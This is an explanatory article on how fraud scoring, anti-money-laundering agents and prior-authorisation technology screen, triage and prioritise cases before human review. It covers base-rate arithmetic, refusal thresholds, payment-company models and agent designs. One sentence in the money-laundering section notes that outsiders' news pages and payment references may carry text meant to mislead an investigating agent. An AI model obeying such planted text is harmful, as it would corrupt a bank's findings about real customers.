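# AI agents in fraud screening, case triage and transaction prioritisation before human review in finance and healthcare

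## What do screening, triage and prioritisation before human review involve?

Banks, payment companies, health insurers and hospitals receive far more payments, claims, treatment requests and scans than their staff could examine one by one. Software checks them first, lets most pass, stops some, and sends the rest to people, often with a score and increasingly with a written account of the case. Older software uses fixed rules and statistical models. Newer systems use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to look up records, write an assessment and recommend or make a decision. Human reviewers come in late, and how much they can still change depends on what the software has already decided.

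### A payment, an alert and a treatment request

Stripe, a payment processor, screens card payments at online shops before any employee sees them. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a model weighs hundreds of risk factors while the customer waits and gives the payment a score from 0 to 99. By default, Stripe blocks payments that score 75 or more. Payments that score from 65 to 74 count as elevated risk but still go through, as do those with lower scores. Some shops also have a review queue, where an employee can look at the elevated-risk payments. According to Stripe's *Review payments*, the payments in that queue have typically gone through already, so the employee chooses between leaving a payment alone and refunding it. By then, the software has also determined which of the day's other payments nobody will review.

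US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so money launderers often split a large sum into smaller transactions to stay under that limit, a technique called structuring. If a customer deposits $3,000 in cash ten times in two weeks, the bank's monitoring software may raise an alert, a flag that the account may need investigation, because it adds up small deposits over 15 days and the total has reached its $30,000 threshold. An analyst then researches the customer and passes the findings to a final decision maker, who decides whether to file a suspicious activity report, which US financial institutions must send to the authorities when they suspect money laundering or another crime. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, describes this sequence. The software selects the customer for review, but it does not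 stop the deposits or determine that they are suspicious. The bank's 30 days for filing start when a review finds the activity suspicious, not when the software raises the alert.

A surgeon in Ohio wants to implant a nerve stimulator in a patient on Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. The surgeon requests prior authorisation, an insurer's approval before treatment. Since January 2026, private technology companies have handled such requests in six states under a trial called WISeR. Under the *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the company first checks that the request is complete and within the trial's scope. If the patient's Medicare number is wrong, the company dismisses the request without reviewing medical necessity. Otherwise, it uses "enhanced technology" and clinicians to compare the request with Medicare's coverage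 criteria. A clinician must carry out a medical review before the company refuses a request on those criteria, but the guide doesn't require one before an approval. So when a clinician reviews a likely refusal, the technology may already have sorted the request and compared it with the criteria.

### The basic terms

Screening means checking every item and deciding which to pass and which to stop or flag. Stripe's scoring of each payment and the bank's 15-day filter are both examples.

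Triage sorts flagged cases or waiting patients by urgency or risk to determine what kind of attention each gets. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes triage of money-laundering alerts as a choice between dismissing the alert as explainable, continuing to monitor the customer, and escalating to a deeper investigation. A case's disposition is the decision that ends it (close, escalate, approve or deny).

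Prioritisation sets the order in which people handle the cases in a queue. Because it removes no cases, it is the mildest intervention as long as staff reach the end of the queue. If they don't, a low rank has the same effect as a dismissal, except that no one has recorded a decision.

### Scoring models and AI agents

A scoring model only turns the features of an item, such as a payment, into a number, such as a probability of fraud. People set the thresholds that determine what happens to a payment with a given score. US bank regulators have this sort of tool in mind when they write about models. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates". It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

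The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use it for any compound software system that contains an AI model and takes actions in an environment. This would arguably include a system that blocks payments based on a fraud score. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes a scale that reserves the word for fully autonomous AI, but also notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. A definition between these two is useful for fraud and claims work. Under this definition, an AI agent runs on a language model and takes several steps with tools, such as querying records and drafting a report, to reach a recommendation or a decision.

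*AMLBench* (2026), a benchmark of real money-laundering incidents on blockchains, includes an agent that investigates each case in rounds. The agent starts with a blockchain, a time window and a few initial clues. In each round, the language model reads the history so far and chooses one or more queries, and the results are added to the history. In simplified notation, the action in round t is aₜ = π(g, D, Hₜ₋₁), where g is the written guidance for tracing funds, D describes the available queries and H is the history so far. The investigation ends when the model makes no further queries and submits a valid result.

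When something goes wrong, an auditor can list what a scoring model took into account, because its designers fixed the inputs in advance. An agent's evidence depends on its own earlier choices. If it follows the wrong transfer early on, it may never retrieve the transactions that would have corrected the mistake, and its final report can be well argued but based on the wrong transactions.

Many products sold as agents are scoring models with a language model added. The score ranks the alerts as it did before, and the language model writes a paragraph about each. A quick test for an agent is whether it chooses what to look at next based on what it has just found. Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025) reports an estimate by Gartner, a market research firm, that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors were real and the rest had renamed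 chatbots, assistants and similar products. The estimate covers every industry and gives no separate figure for fraud or insurance software, so it supports only the general point that many vendors relabel existing products. Napier AI, which sells anti-money-laundering software, also warns against rebranding any AI feature as "agentic".

Where a real agent is present, it usually works after a scoring model rather than replacing it. *FAA Framework* (2025) describes the usual arrangement for card fraud, in which banks and card networks score each transaction and a score above a threshold raises an alert for a human analyst. The framework gives the analyst's investigation to a language model, which therefore receives only the transactions that scored above the threshold.

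### Five degrees of delegation

An organisation can hand over more or less of the work, whichever kind of software it uses. It helps to distinguish five degrees.

| Degree | What the software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Orders the queue | Investigate and decide each case they reach |
| Draft | Gathers evidence and writes up the case | Check the write-up and decide |
| Recommend | Proposes a disposition | Accept or reject the proposal |
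| Clear | Approves or closes the cases it classes as harmless | Decide the remaining cases |
| Stop | Blocks, denies or freezes on its own | Deal with complaints and appeals |

Stripe's review queue, which the company describes as a prioritised list, is an example of ranking. In *Co-Investigator AI*, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) built a group of agents for drafting. The agents identify the likely type of crime, gather outside information and write a suspicious activity report, which human investigators then revise. Torres and colleagues' system also recommends whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate each alert, and gives a confidence level, the evidence for each main claim and suggested next steps. An analyst still decides, but people tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it (automation bias).

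Systems can recommend actions without a language model. Stripe's scoring models, for example, suggest which completed payments a shop should refund before the customer disputes them. Stripe reports that 72% of payments flagged with "very high" confidence would lead to a dispute or an early fraud warning, compared with 15% of those flagged with "very low" confidence. If a shop accepted every "very high" suggestion, more than a quarter of the payments it refunded would have led to neither.

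US health insurers say they use AI to approve requests for care, not to deny them. In *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* (2026), a presentation to state insurance regulators, the trade associations AHIP and BCBSA make a commitment headed "AI Limited to Approvals", under which a licensed clinician reviews every denial based on medical necessity. They also promise that by 2027 insurers will give at least 80% of approvals in real time when the request arrives electronically with full documentation, which leaves little time for a person to read the file. In *Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments*, the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, disputes the insurers' claim that AI does not deny care without a clinician's input. The commitment also doesn't cover denials for other reasons, such as missing paperwork. The banking counterpart of real-time approval is automatic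 closure, in which a system closes an alert as harmless without a person looking at it.

Stopping a transaction is the furthest degree of delegation, and Stripe leaves this to a plain scoring model, which blocks high-risk payments by default. The more elaborate agents of Naik and colleagues and of Torres and colleagues leave the decision to a person. The degree of delegation is therefore a poor guide to how advanced the software is. Feng and colleagues likewise argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision separate from its capability. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from an operator who directs everything to an observer who can only watch. Such scales predate AI agents, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely.

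Those scales fit one person working with one machine. A screening system can operate at several degrees of automation at once, depending on the case. Stripe clears a payment that scores 23, may queue one that scores 68 for review, and blocks one that scores 92. A company can truthfully say such a system has human review, because a person looks at the cases with middle scores.

### What the reviewer cannot correct

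Reviewers who see only the cases that software passes on cannot correct its mistakes in the cases it filters out, whereas they can reject a recommendation or rewrite a draft. If the software lets a fraudulent payment through as normal, a more skilled review team, or one twice the size, would still not see it.

In an example from the FFIEC manual, a bank discovers that its filter for structuring flags only cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, although people who structure their deposits stay slightly below that figure. An analyst at this bank could handle every alert perfectly and never notice the gap, because those deposits raise no alerts. Only someone who examines the filter itself will find it. Under the manual, banks should therefore test their thresholds periodically and have someone independent validate the system.

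Payment companies learn of many frauds they missed because cardholders notice and dispute charges they did not make. Money laundering has no equivalent, because the customer who benefits from a missed alert has no reason to report it. When the software wrongly stops something, the person affected will often complain, though the remedy can be partial. For example, a shop can put a wrongly blocked customer on Stripe's allow list, but that does not retry the lost payment. Delegating clearing to software is therefore riskier than it sounds, at least in fraud and money-laundering work, because wrongly cleared cases are more likely to go unnoticed.

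The omissions can also carry over into later versions of the software. As *FAA Framework* notes, banks usually feed the results of investigations back into their detection systems, as new rules or as training data. Investigations cover the cases the system flagged, so if it misses a type of fraud that no victim reports, the next version has no confirmed examples of that fraud to learn from.

### Why most flags are false, and why the order matters

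Suppose a payment company screens 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are fraudulent. This share, called the base rate, is in a realistic range. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) used a set of 284,807 card transactions, of which 482, or about 0.17%, were fraudulent. Suppose also that the system catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate payments.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
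|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The 9,990 legitimate payments that this system flags are false positives, and the 100 fraudulent payments that it passes are false negatives. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of fraudulent payments that it flags (900 of 1,000, or 90%). The false positive rate is the share of legitimate payments that it flags (9,990 of 999,000, or 1%). Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent (900 of 10,890, or about 8%).

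It is easy to confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are false. The first is 1% here and the second is about 92%, and both describe the same system on the same day. The gap comes from the base rate. With sensitivity s, false positive rate f and base rate b,

precision = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b)).

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates. Catching every fraud would raise precision only from 8% to 9%. Halving the false positive rate to 0.5% would raise it to 15%, and the rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the flags to be genuine. Overall accuracy is no guide, because this system classifies 99.0% of payments correctly, while a system that flagged nothing would score 99.9%.

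The company can estimate precision from its reviewers' findings. Sensitivity, or recall, is harder to estimate because it depends on the 100 frauds among the 989,110 payments that nobody reviewed. Stripe partly addresses this by altering the reported risk score on a small subset of payments to measure recall and the false positive rate, presumably because this lets through some payments it would normally block, so it can see whether they were legitimate.

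Suppose the company has a team that can review 2,000 cases a day. The system flags 10,890 cases a day, about five and a half days' work, so the team will never catch up. If it reviews them in random order, it will find about 165 of the 900 frauds. If the system ranks every fraud above every legitimate payment, the team will find all 900 and also review 1,100 legitimate payments. The reviewers and the flags are the same in both cases, so the order of the queue accounts for the whole difference of 735 frauds a day. Real rankings give results somewhere between these two.

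A default rule decides the outcome of the 8,890 cases that the team never opens. Letting these payments through also lets through the remaining frauds, while holding them leaves thousands of legitimate customers a day waiting for a review that will not happen.

Because investigators can review only a limited number of cases, researchers often judge fraud systems solely by the cases they rank highest. *The fraud loss for selecting the model complexity in fraud detection* (2021) treats the task as maximising "precision at k", the share of true frauds among the k highest-ranked cases, where k is the number that investigators can handle. In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), which used data from the payment company Worldline, investigators could check only 100 cards a day, while there were roughly 200,000 transactions a day.

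Precision at k counts every fraud equally, which may not be what the company wants. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) fixes an alert budget, the top 0.1% to 5% of transactions by score, and also measures the share of fraudulent dollars within it. The team of 2,000, which has a budget of 0.2%, will open a near-certain fraud of $20 before a likely one of $5,000 if its list is ordered by probability. Ordering the list by expected loss will recover more money, but the team will overlook more small frauds and their victims.

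## How are payments screened for fraud within seconds?

The bank that issued a customer's card must approve or decline a payment while the customer is still at the checkout, so software decides nearly all individual payments. People influence those decisions mainly by choosing thresholds and rules in advance. A shop that has not yet shipped its goods has more time and can have an employee look at a suspicious order.

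### From checkout to the bank's answer

Suppose a customer orders a $100 pair of shoes online. The shop's payment processor, such as Stripe, receives the card number, the amount, and details of the customer's device, internet connection and delivery address. It scores the payment for fraud risk before passing it on. According to ByteByteGo's newsletter article *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms*, Stripe does this using more than 1,000 signals in under 100 milliseconds. If the payment passes, the request goes through the shop's bank to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, which adds its own risk score and forwards the request to the bank that issued the card. The issuing bank checks that the account is open and has enough money or credit, applies its own models and rules, and sends an approval or refusal back along the same route. This usually takes a second or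 two. The money moves between the banks later, often the next day.

Card networks handle too many payments for people to take part in each decision. Visa counted 329 billion transactions in its 2025 financial year, or 901 million a day, including some that other networks processed. In Visa's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the company reported 72 billion processed transactions in one quarter, 10% more than a year earlier. Mastercard said in 2024 that its system scored 143 billion transactions a year for banks, and that a new version would take less than 50 milliseconds. If Visa sent only one payment in a thousand to a person, its staff would have to review 901,000 payments a day.

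A payment message holds little information. *TransactionGPT* (2025), a paper from Visa's research department, lists 10 to 20 basic fields, such as the amount, the time, the merchant and the merchant's line of business. Data scientists add hundreds of calculated features, such as the cardholder's average spending over the past 30 days. The paper compares several new models with Visa's production model on an internal measure of how well each detects anomalous payments. Models given only the basic fields of a cardholder's recent payments did 87% to 91% worse than the production model. A model given a single payment, but with about 400 calculated features, did 7.7% better. This suggests that much of a fraud model's performance comes from the features that people design for it.

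Banks and shops then apply rules in addition to the score. A bank might decline any payment above $2,000 from a country where the customer has never shopped, or approve a subscription the customer has paid for years even if its score is somewhat high. An older Visa announcement, carried by FF News, describes a score for detecting guessed card numbers that clients combine with a rules engine. Rules are crude, but staff can write one within hours of spotting a new attack. Datos Insights' *The Smart Approval Advantage* (2026), a consultancy's report, argues that banks apply too many rules as blanket refusals, treating a long-time customer's Netflix payment the same as a first charge at an unknown merchant.

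The bank can then approve the payment, decline it, or ask the customer to confirm it in a banking app or enter a one-time code. Asking the customer takes longer but gives the bank new evidence. Shops, more often than banks, hold orders for review, and can do so by delaying shipping after the bank has approved the payment. Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), based on a survey Visa co-sponsored of 1,278 merchant professionals, found that merchants screen 21% of orders by hand on average, down from 25% in 2024. They decline 18% of the orders they screen this way, so employees accept most of them.

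### When refusing a payment is worth it

The simplest way to set a threshold is to compare the expected cost of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, L the loss from approving a fraud, and C the cost of refusing an honest customer. Approving costs p·L on average, because the loss occurs only if the payment is fraudulent. Refusing costs (1 − p)·C on average, because it does harm only if the customer is honest. Refusing is cheaper when

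p·L > (1 − p)·C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L).

The $100 shoes cost the shop $70. If the shop approves a fraudulent order, it returns the payment to the cardholder, loses the shoes and pays, say, a $15 dispute fee, so L is $85. If it refuses an honest customer, it loses $30 of profit and perhaps $10 of future business, so C is $40. The shop should refuse the order when the probability of fraud exceeds 40/125, or 32%. The same arithmetic gives very different thresholds for other sellers, and for a bank that bears the fraud loss itself.

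| Who decides | C | L | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe shop, $100 order | $40 | $85 | 32% |
| Software seller, $100 order, no cost per copy | $110 | $15 | 88% |
| Electronics shop, $1,000 order, goods cost $950 | $60 | $965 | 6% |
| Issuing bank, $100 payment, earns $2 and risks $10 of future business | $12 | $100 | 11% |

The electronics shop is right to refuse an order with a 6% chance of fraud, although refusing orders at that level turns away about 16 honest customers for each fraud it stops. A bank and a shop can also disagree about a payment. When the customer has passed a challenge, the issuing bank usually bears the loss from fraud, so the shop wants the bank to approve every payment, while the bank wants to refuse any with more than an 11% chance of fraud.

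The rule works only if p is a real probability. A score of 75 out of 99 does not necessarily mean a 75% chance of fraud. To use the formula, a company must check that when its model gives payments a 10% probability of fraud, about 10% of them turn out to be fraudulent.

Many systems challenge customers with middling scores because doing so can cost less than either approving or refusing their orders. Suppose that 10% of honest customers give up when the shoe shop challenges them, and that 20% of fraudsters get through. If the probability of fraud is p, a challenge costs (1 − p) × $4 + p × $17 on average. That is cheaper than approving when p is above about 6%, and cheaper than refusing when p is below about 68%. Challenges let the shop save many of the orders above 32% that it would otherwise refuse, but they also inconvenience many customers it would have approved without question.

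### How many honest customers are refused?

Merchants can only estimate what share of orders they wrongly refuse, because they can't confirm whether a refused payment would have been honest. In the survey that Visa co-sponsored, 65% put the share between 2% and 10% of orders, most of them towards the lower end. PYMNTS's *47% of Merchants Say False Declines Cost Them Sales* reports that 47% of merchants believe they wrongly decline up to 5% of legitimate orders.

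ByteByteGo estimates that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. At that rate, shops that refuse 3% of honest orders turn away about 30 honest customers for every attempted fraud. But the merchants in Visa's survey estimated that 3.5% of their orders were fraudulent, perhaps because many of them count false refund claims and similar abuse. At that rate, the shops would refuse roughly one honest order for every fraudulent order they receive.

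Dollar estimates are inconsistent too. Datos Insights puts the worldwide cost of false declines at $213 billion in 2025 and expects $297 billion by 2029, while PYMNTS cites $50 billion in lost revenue. Digital Transactions reported a much older estimate by the research firm Javelin that US merchants lost $118 billion in sales to false declines in a year, compared with $9 billion of actual card fraud. About 15% of cardholders had at least one payment wrongly refused.

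Such totals probably overstate the damage to shops. PaymentsJournal's *Using Artificial Intelligence, Visa Is Combatting Fraud* cites a study in which 51% of cardholders who had a payment wrongly declined used another card. In those cases the shop still made its sale, but the bank that refused the payment lost its fee and may also have lost its place as the customer's first choice of card. The formula's C can therefore be small for one business and large for another even when they refuse the same person, so a single worldwide total is of little use for setting a threshold.

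### Models trained on billions of payments

Many fraud models in production are gradient-boosted trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the calculated features, and each new tree corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones. These models are fast and fairly easy to interpret, but people have to think of useful features for them.

Since 2025, the large payment companies have promoted a different kind of model, which uses the transformer design behind language models but learns from sequences of payments instead of text. Visa's *Large transaction models (LTMs)* (2026) describes training the model to predict a cardholder's next transaction, much as a language model predicts the next word. This teaches it what ordinary spending looks like without labelled examples of fraud. Its main output is an embedding, a list of numbers that describes a payment in the context of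 the cardholder's history and of commerce in general. A conventional fraud model can use these numbers as additional features, so the new model usually improves the existing score instead of replacing it.

The companies hope to reduce false positives among payments that are unusual but legitimate. *Meet Mastercard's new generative AI model* (Flinter, 2026) gives the example of a wedding ring, an expensive and very rare purchase that Mastercard's current models often flag. In the company's experiments, its new model was better at recognising such purchases as legitimate. Flinter, an engineer at Mastercard, wrote in March 2026 that the company was training the new model on billions of transactions and planned to combine it with the current ones.

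The reported gains are large, but all of them come from the companies themselves:

- Stripe said in May 2025 that its model raised the detection of card testing on large businesses by 64%. In card testing, criminals make many small charges to find out which stolen cards still work. WhiteSight's *Stripe's Fraud Detection and Prevention System Is Secretly Its Best Salesman* gives the underlying rates as 59% before and 97% after. If so, the share of attacks that Stripe missed fell from 41% to 3%, which is more impressive than the 64% suggests.
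- Stripe also reports that fraud models customised for individual businesses detect at least 15% more fraud among early adopters, with no more false positives.
- Visa reports that a trial model caught more than five times as much fraud by value as a production model when both wrongly flagged five payments for every fraud they caught. At that ratio, one flag in six is correct. Visa's chart goes up to only 50% of fraud value, so the production model must have caught less than 10% at this setting. The company calls the results illustrative.

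Visa's research paper *TREASURE* (Yeh, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a 111% improvement over production systems in detecting abnormal behaviour, while its *TransactionGPT* paper reports about 22%. Visa published both figures, and a gain of more than 400%, for similar models within about a year. The measures and the older models used for comparison differ, and the measure in *TransactionGPT* is secret, so a bank cannot use these figures to predict what it would gain by switching.

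Making a model larger does not always help either. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business cash flow, discusses PRAGMA, a model trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users. When its developers made PRAGMA a hundred times larger, it barely improved at predicting whether a subscription payment would recur. That task is easier than detecting fraud, where fraudsters change their methods, but the result is a reason not to expect steady gains from size alone.

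### When the money arrives in ten seconds

Card payments leave some time to correct a mistake. The shop can cancel an order before shipping it, and the cardholder can dispute the charge. With an instant bank transfer, the recipient can forward or withdraw the money within seconds, and the sender's bank often cannot get it back.

In the European Union, the Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 requires the recipient's bank to make the money available within ten seconds of the sender's bank receiving the order, at any hour, every day. Banks in the euro area have had to accept these transfers since January 2025 and offer them to senders since October 2025. The limit leaves time for a model to score the payment and perhaps for a warning to appear on the customer's screen, but not for an employee to open the case.

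The regulation therefore changed how banks screen for sanctions. Banks used to compare the names on each transfer with lists of people whose assets the EU had frozen. Common names produced false matches, and an employee had to resolve each one while the payment was on hold. Banks that offer instant transfers must now check their own customers against the EU's lists at least once a day, and immediately when new sanctions take effect. They may not repeat this check on the payer and the recipient during the transfer, so staff can resolve a doubtful match without delaying a payment. Daily checks would not work for fraud, because a customer may start following a scammer's instructions between checks.

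Since October 2024, UK rules have let banks delay an outgoing payment for longer when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. The deadline for delivering the money is then the end of the fourth business day instead of the next, which the government describes as up to 72 hours of extra time. The bank must have its grounds for suspicion by the end of the next business day, and it may use the delay only to contact the customer or others, such as the police, and decide whether to go ahead. Since most UK transfers otherwise arrive within seconds, software still has to pick out the suspicious ones almost at once, and only those benefit from human review.

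Payment companies are now selling scores for these transfers too. In September, Visa (2026) announced a new version of A2A Protect, which scores transfers between bank accounts before the money leaves. Visa says the product increased fraud detection by 75% in its first six months of use and can reduce unnecessary alerts by more than 40%, but it does not give the detection rate before the increase.

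### Freezing suspected mule accounts in Hong Kong

A bank can also intervene at the account that receives the payment. Scammers move stolen money through mule accounts, and some use shell companies to open them. *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), a report from Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, describes how a large, unnamed bank dealt with such accounts among its business customers.

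The bank built two systems. The first scores companies' account applications using device data, similarity to earlier applications and business records, then accepts each application, rejects it or sends it to an employee. The second monitors existing customers with a machine-learning model and a set of indicators that people can interpret. When it finds suspicious behaviour, the bank can review the customer, file an internal report or restrict payments from the account. Connecting this system to its existing fraud controls let the bank freeze funds in near real time. Previously, it had investigated after the money had moved.

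The machine-learning model moved 42% of customers from medium risk, their rating under the older rules, to high risk. The bank escalated 70% of these customers for investigation, and "40% of these customers" lost their accounts over concerns about financial crime. HKMA's wording leaves unclear whether the 40% is a share of the customers moved to high risk or only of those escalated, so the bank ended its relationship with either 400 or 280 of every 1,000 customers moved to high risk. The 42% is also hard to interpret, but it probably doesn't refer to all of the bank's business customers, because the bank would then have investigated 29% of its business customers.

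On either reading, investigators agreed with the model often enough to suggest that the old rules had missed real problems. But a closed account shows only that the bank was suspicious, and HKMA doesn't report how many of these customers turned out to be criminals. It also doesn't say how many legitimate payments the bank froze, how long it took to release them, or whether an employee approved each freeze. These details matter because a freeze can leave a small company unable to pay its staff while the bank investigates.

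### Where language-model agents come in

The systems that approve or refuse payments are still mostly scoring models and rules. This is partly because they are fast, and partly because payment records consist largely of numbers and codes, for which a language model's knowledge of language is of limited use. Visa's *TransactionGPT* was faster and more accurate than fine-tuned language models at predicting the type of merchant a cardholder would pay next. Using a language model to represent the descriptions of merchant categories helped a little, raising TransactionGPT's gain over Visa's production model from 19.2% to 22.5%.

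Agents instead handle tasks around the payment that can take minutes. The fraud-software company Feedzai sells an agent called Farol. According to IT Finanzmagazin's *KI-Agent Farol hilft Bank-IT-Teams bei Betrugsbekämpfung* (2026), it retrieves and summarises the data behind an alert, drafts suspicious activity reports, finds rules that cause many false alarms without catching fraud, and recommends more precise thresholds. Feedzai claims that Farol makes handling alerts 20% faster and drafting reports up to twelve times faster. Visa (2026) has also added an agentic tool for complex investigations to A2A Protect, and the Hong Kong bank uses generative AI to summarise signs of money laundering.

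Proposing rules is the most consequential of these jobs, because a poor threshold affects every later payment until someone notices, while a poor summary can mislead an analyst about only one case. A rule that catches no fraud may still be useful, because criminals may know about it and avoid triggering it. Before removing such a rule, a bank could ask the agent for evidence that the fraud it was meant to stop has ended or that another control would catch that fraud.

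HKMA found a similar division of labour among Hong Kong's banks in 2026. The banks used AI mainly to summarise cases, triage alerts and draft text, and few had autonomous agents in their core detection systems. In the survey that Visa co-sponsored, 53% of online merchants said they used generative AI in fraud management. Only 32% of the members of the Merchant Risk Council, a trade body, used it, compared with 82% of other large merchants, yet the members reported lower fraud rates. The survey included only 69 members, and they differ from other merchants in many ways, so the results don't show that generative AI makes screening worse. They also don't support the idea that merchants need it to screen well.

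### When the customer is also software

Customers are also starting to use AI agents to shop and pay for them. In the same survey, 19% of merchants said they had a plan and the technology to accept such payments, and 63% were exploring or introducing it.

Shopping agents make screening harder because many of its signals describe a person at a device. A processor may recognise the customer's phone, usual location and normal time of day, and how they move through the shop's pages. An agent may connect from a data centre, fill in the form instantly and buy from a shop the customer has never visited because the price was lowest. Until recently, an order like that was a good sign of an automated attack. A model that still treats such orders as attacks will refuse honest customers. But if the company trains the model to accept them, criminals with stolen cards can use shopping agents too, and their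 orders will look much like everyone else's.

Past data offers little help in screening purchases made by AI agents. The Stack's *Stripe's semantics of money AI turns heads* points out that the data behind Stripe's payments model largely predates agents with the authority to pay. The article quotes AI adviser Paolo Baldriga, who warns that outdated fraud patterns could cause both false positives and false negatives. Retraining will help only once enough agent purchases have known outcomes, and cardholders can take weeks to notice and dispute a fraudulent charge.

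Payment networks are trying to replace the lost signals with proof of identity. In June 2026, Visa (2026) announced a directory of shopping agents and merchants that it has verified. It is also adding information to its payment tokens, the codes that stand in for card numbers, about who is paying, where the token is being used and how it has been used before. The directory can help a shop distinguish a known company's agent from an anonymous program, but it cannot establish that the person instructing the agent is the cardholder or that the agent bought what the customer asked for. The added token information may help confirm that the person is the cardholder, but a payment that an authorised agent makes by mistake can still carry a genuine token and valid permission, which gives a fraud model little basis for stopping it.

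## How do AI agents investigate money-laundering alerts, and how well?

Banks can take weeks over a money-laundering alert, compared with about a second for a card payment. Investigators spend much of that time looking up records and writing, which suits language models, so some banks now give this work to AI agents. Most suppliers that describe these agents say people still make the final decision. In two tests with published methods, such systems missed between a quarter and two-fifths of what they should have found, and nearly everything in the largest cases.

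### From a transaction to a report

Monitoring software usually examines transactions after they have gone through, often in overnight batches. It compares each customer's activity with scenarios, which are rules describing behaviour typical of money laundering, and raises an alert when one matches. One scenario might flag cash deposits that add up to a certain total, and another might flag money that leaves an account within a day of arriving.

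An analyst then checks whether the activity has an innocent explanation, which may take a few minutes or an hour. If it does, the analyst closes the alert and records the reason. Otherwise the alert becomes a case. A more experienced investigator examines months of transactions, looks for connected accounts, and may ask staff at the customer's branch what they know. The investigator writes up the findings, and a compliance officer or committee decides whether to file a suspicious activity report.

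US banks must generally report suspicious transactions that total $5,000 or more to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit, and must not tell the customer about the report. They need grounds for suspicion but not proof of a crime. Banks seldom learn whether a report helped the police, so they can measure how often their staff found an alert suspicious but cannot tell how often those judgments were right.

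Most alerts are false because launderers try to make their transactions look ordinary, and ordinary customers far outnumber them. Restaurants deposit cash, families send money abroad, and companies empty their accounts on payday, all of which can resemble laundering. HKMA describes a global bank that monitors over a billion transactions a month and filed about 137,000 suspicious activity reports in 2025. If both figures cover the same business, that is one report for roughly every 90,000 transactions. At that rate, a monitoring rule that wrongly flagged one transaction in a thousand would produce about 90 false flags for each report. This comparison is rough because a report usually covers several transactions.

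Banks also have reason to keep their scenarios sensitive, because a regulator may fine them for missing laundering but not for investigating honest customers. Those extra investigations take up staff time. FIS (2026), a supplier of banking software, estimates that US institutions spend $35–40 billion a year on anti-money-laundering work and says that investigators spend most of their time gathering evidence from disconnected systems.

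### What an agent does with one alert

Suppose the customer who deposited $3,000 in cash ten times in two weeks, setting off a structuring alert, owns a nail salon. An agent might handle the alert as follows.

An agent starts by collecting records. The system that Torres and colleagues designed gathers five kinds of evidence: the bank's policies and descriptions of laundering methods, the customer's profile, the reason for the alert, the transactions, and similar past cases. It sets a quota for each kind, so that a long transaction history doesn't crowd out the customer's profile, and it leaves out records that the user has no permission to see. For the salon, the evidence might include an account-opening form stating that the owner expected to deposit $12,000 in cash a month.

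This collection follows a fixed procedure. If most of the salon's cash went to another account the next day, an agent that chooses its own searches could examine that account and might find a network that the fixed procedure would miss.

Next, the agent compares the activity with known patterns of laundering, called typologies. The ten deposits fit structuring, but they also fit a shopkeeper who deposits cash takings most days, so the agent needs evidence that would distinguish the two explanations.

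The agent may also check the owner and the people she pays against sanctions lists and news reports. Common names make this difficult, because a news story about a convicted launderer who shares the owner's name means little unless the age, address or business also matches. Outsiders write the news pages and payment references that the agent reads, so these may contain text intended to mislead it.

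The agent then weighs the evidence. Torres and colleagues require the language model to separate supporting evidence from contradictory or missing evidence. In the salon's case, the deposits are well above the expected amount, which supports suspicion, but a second shop that opened last month is an innocent explanation. The agent should note in the write-up that the bank has no receipts from the new shop, because a fluent account can make an incomplete file look complete.

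The model must cite a numbered item of evidence in every paragraph of its draft explanation. A separate program then checks that each cited item exists and that the amounts and dates match the records. If the draft gives $33,000 where the records show $30,000, the program returns it to the model with a description of the error for another attempt. This check can't detect a relevant account that the system never retrieved, or a poor inference from correct figures.

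Finally, the agent recommends what to do about the alert. For the salon, it might suggest that the bank keep monitoring the account and ask the branch about the second shop. If an investigator escalates the case instead, the same evidence can go into a draft suspicious activity report, which needs to explain who did what, when, where and how, and why it looked suspicious.

### Who makes the decision at banks that use these tools

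In May 2026, FIS announced a Financial Crimes AI Agent that it was building with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The agent gathers evidence when a case opens, compares the activity with known typologies and brings the highest-risk cases to investigators. The first two banks to work with the agent were BMO, a large Canadian bank with a US business, and Amalgamated Bank in New York. The agent was still in development at both banks, so the announcement contains no results from either.

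FIS says that investigators will "remain in control of every decision", while its chief executive, Stephanie Ferris, says that every bank wants "AI that acts, not just assists". These statements are compatible if the agent acts only to gather evidence. But ranking cases also influences decisions, because investigators may look less carefully at cases the agent places near the bottom. FIS doesn't explain in the announcement how those cases are reviewed.

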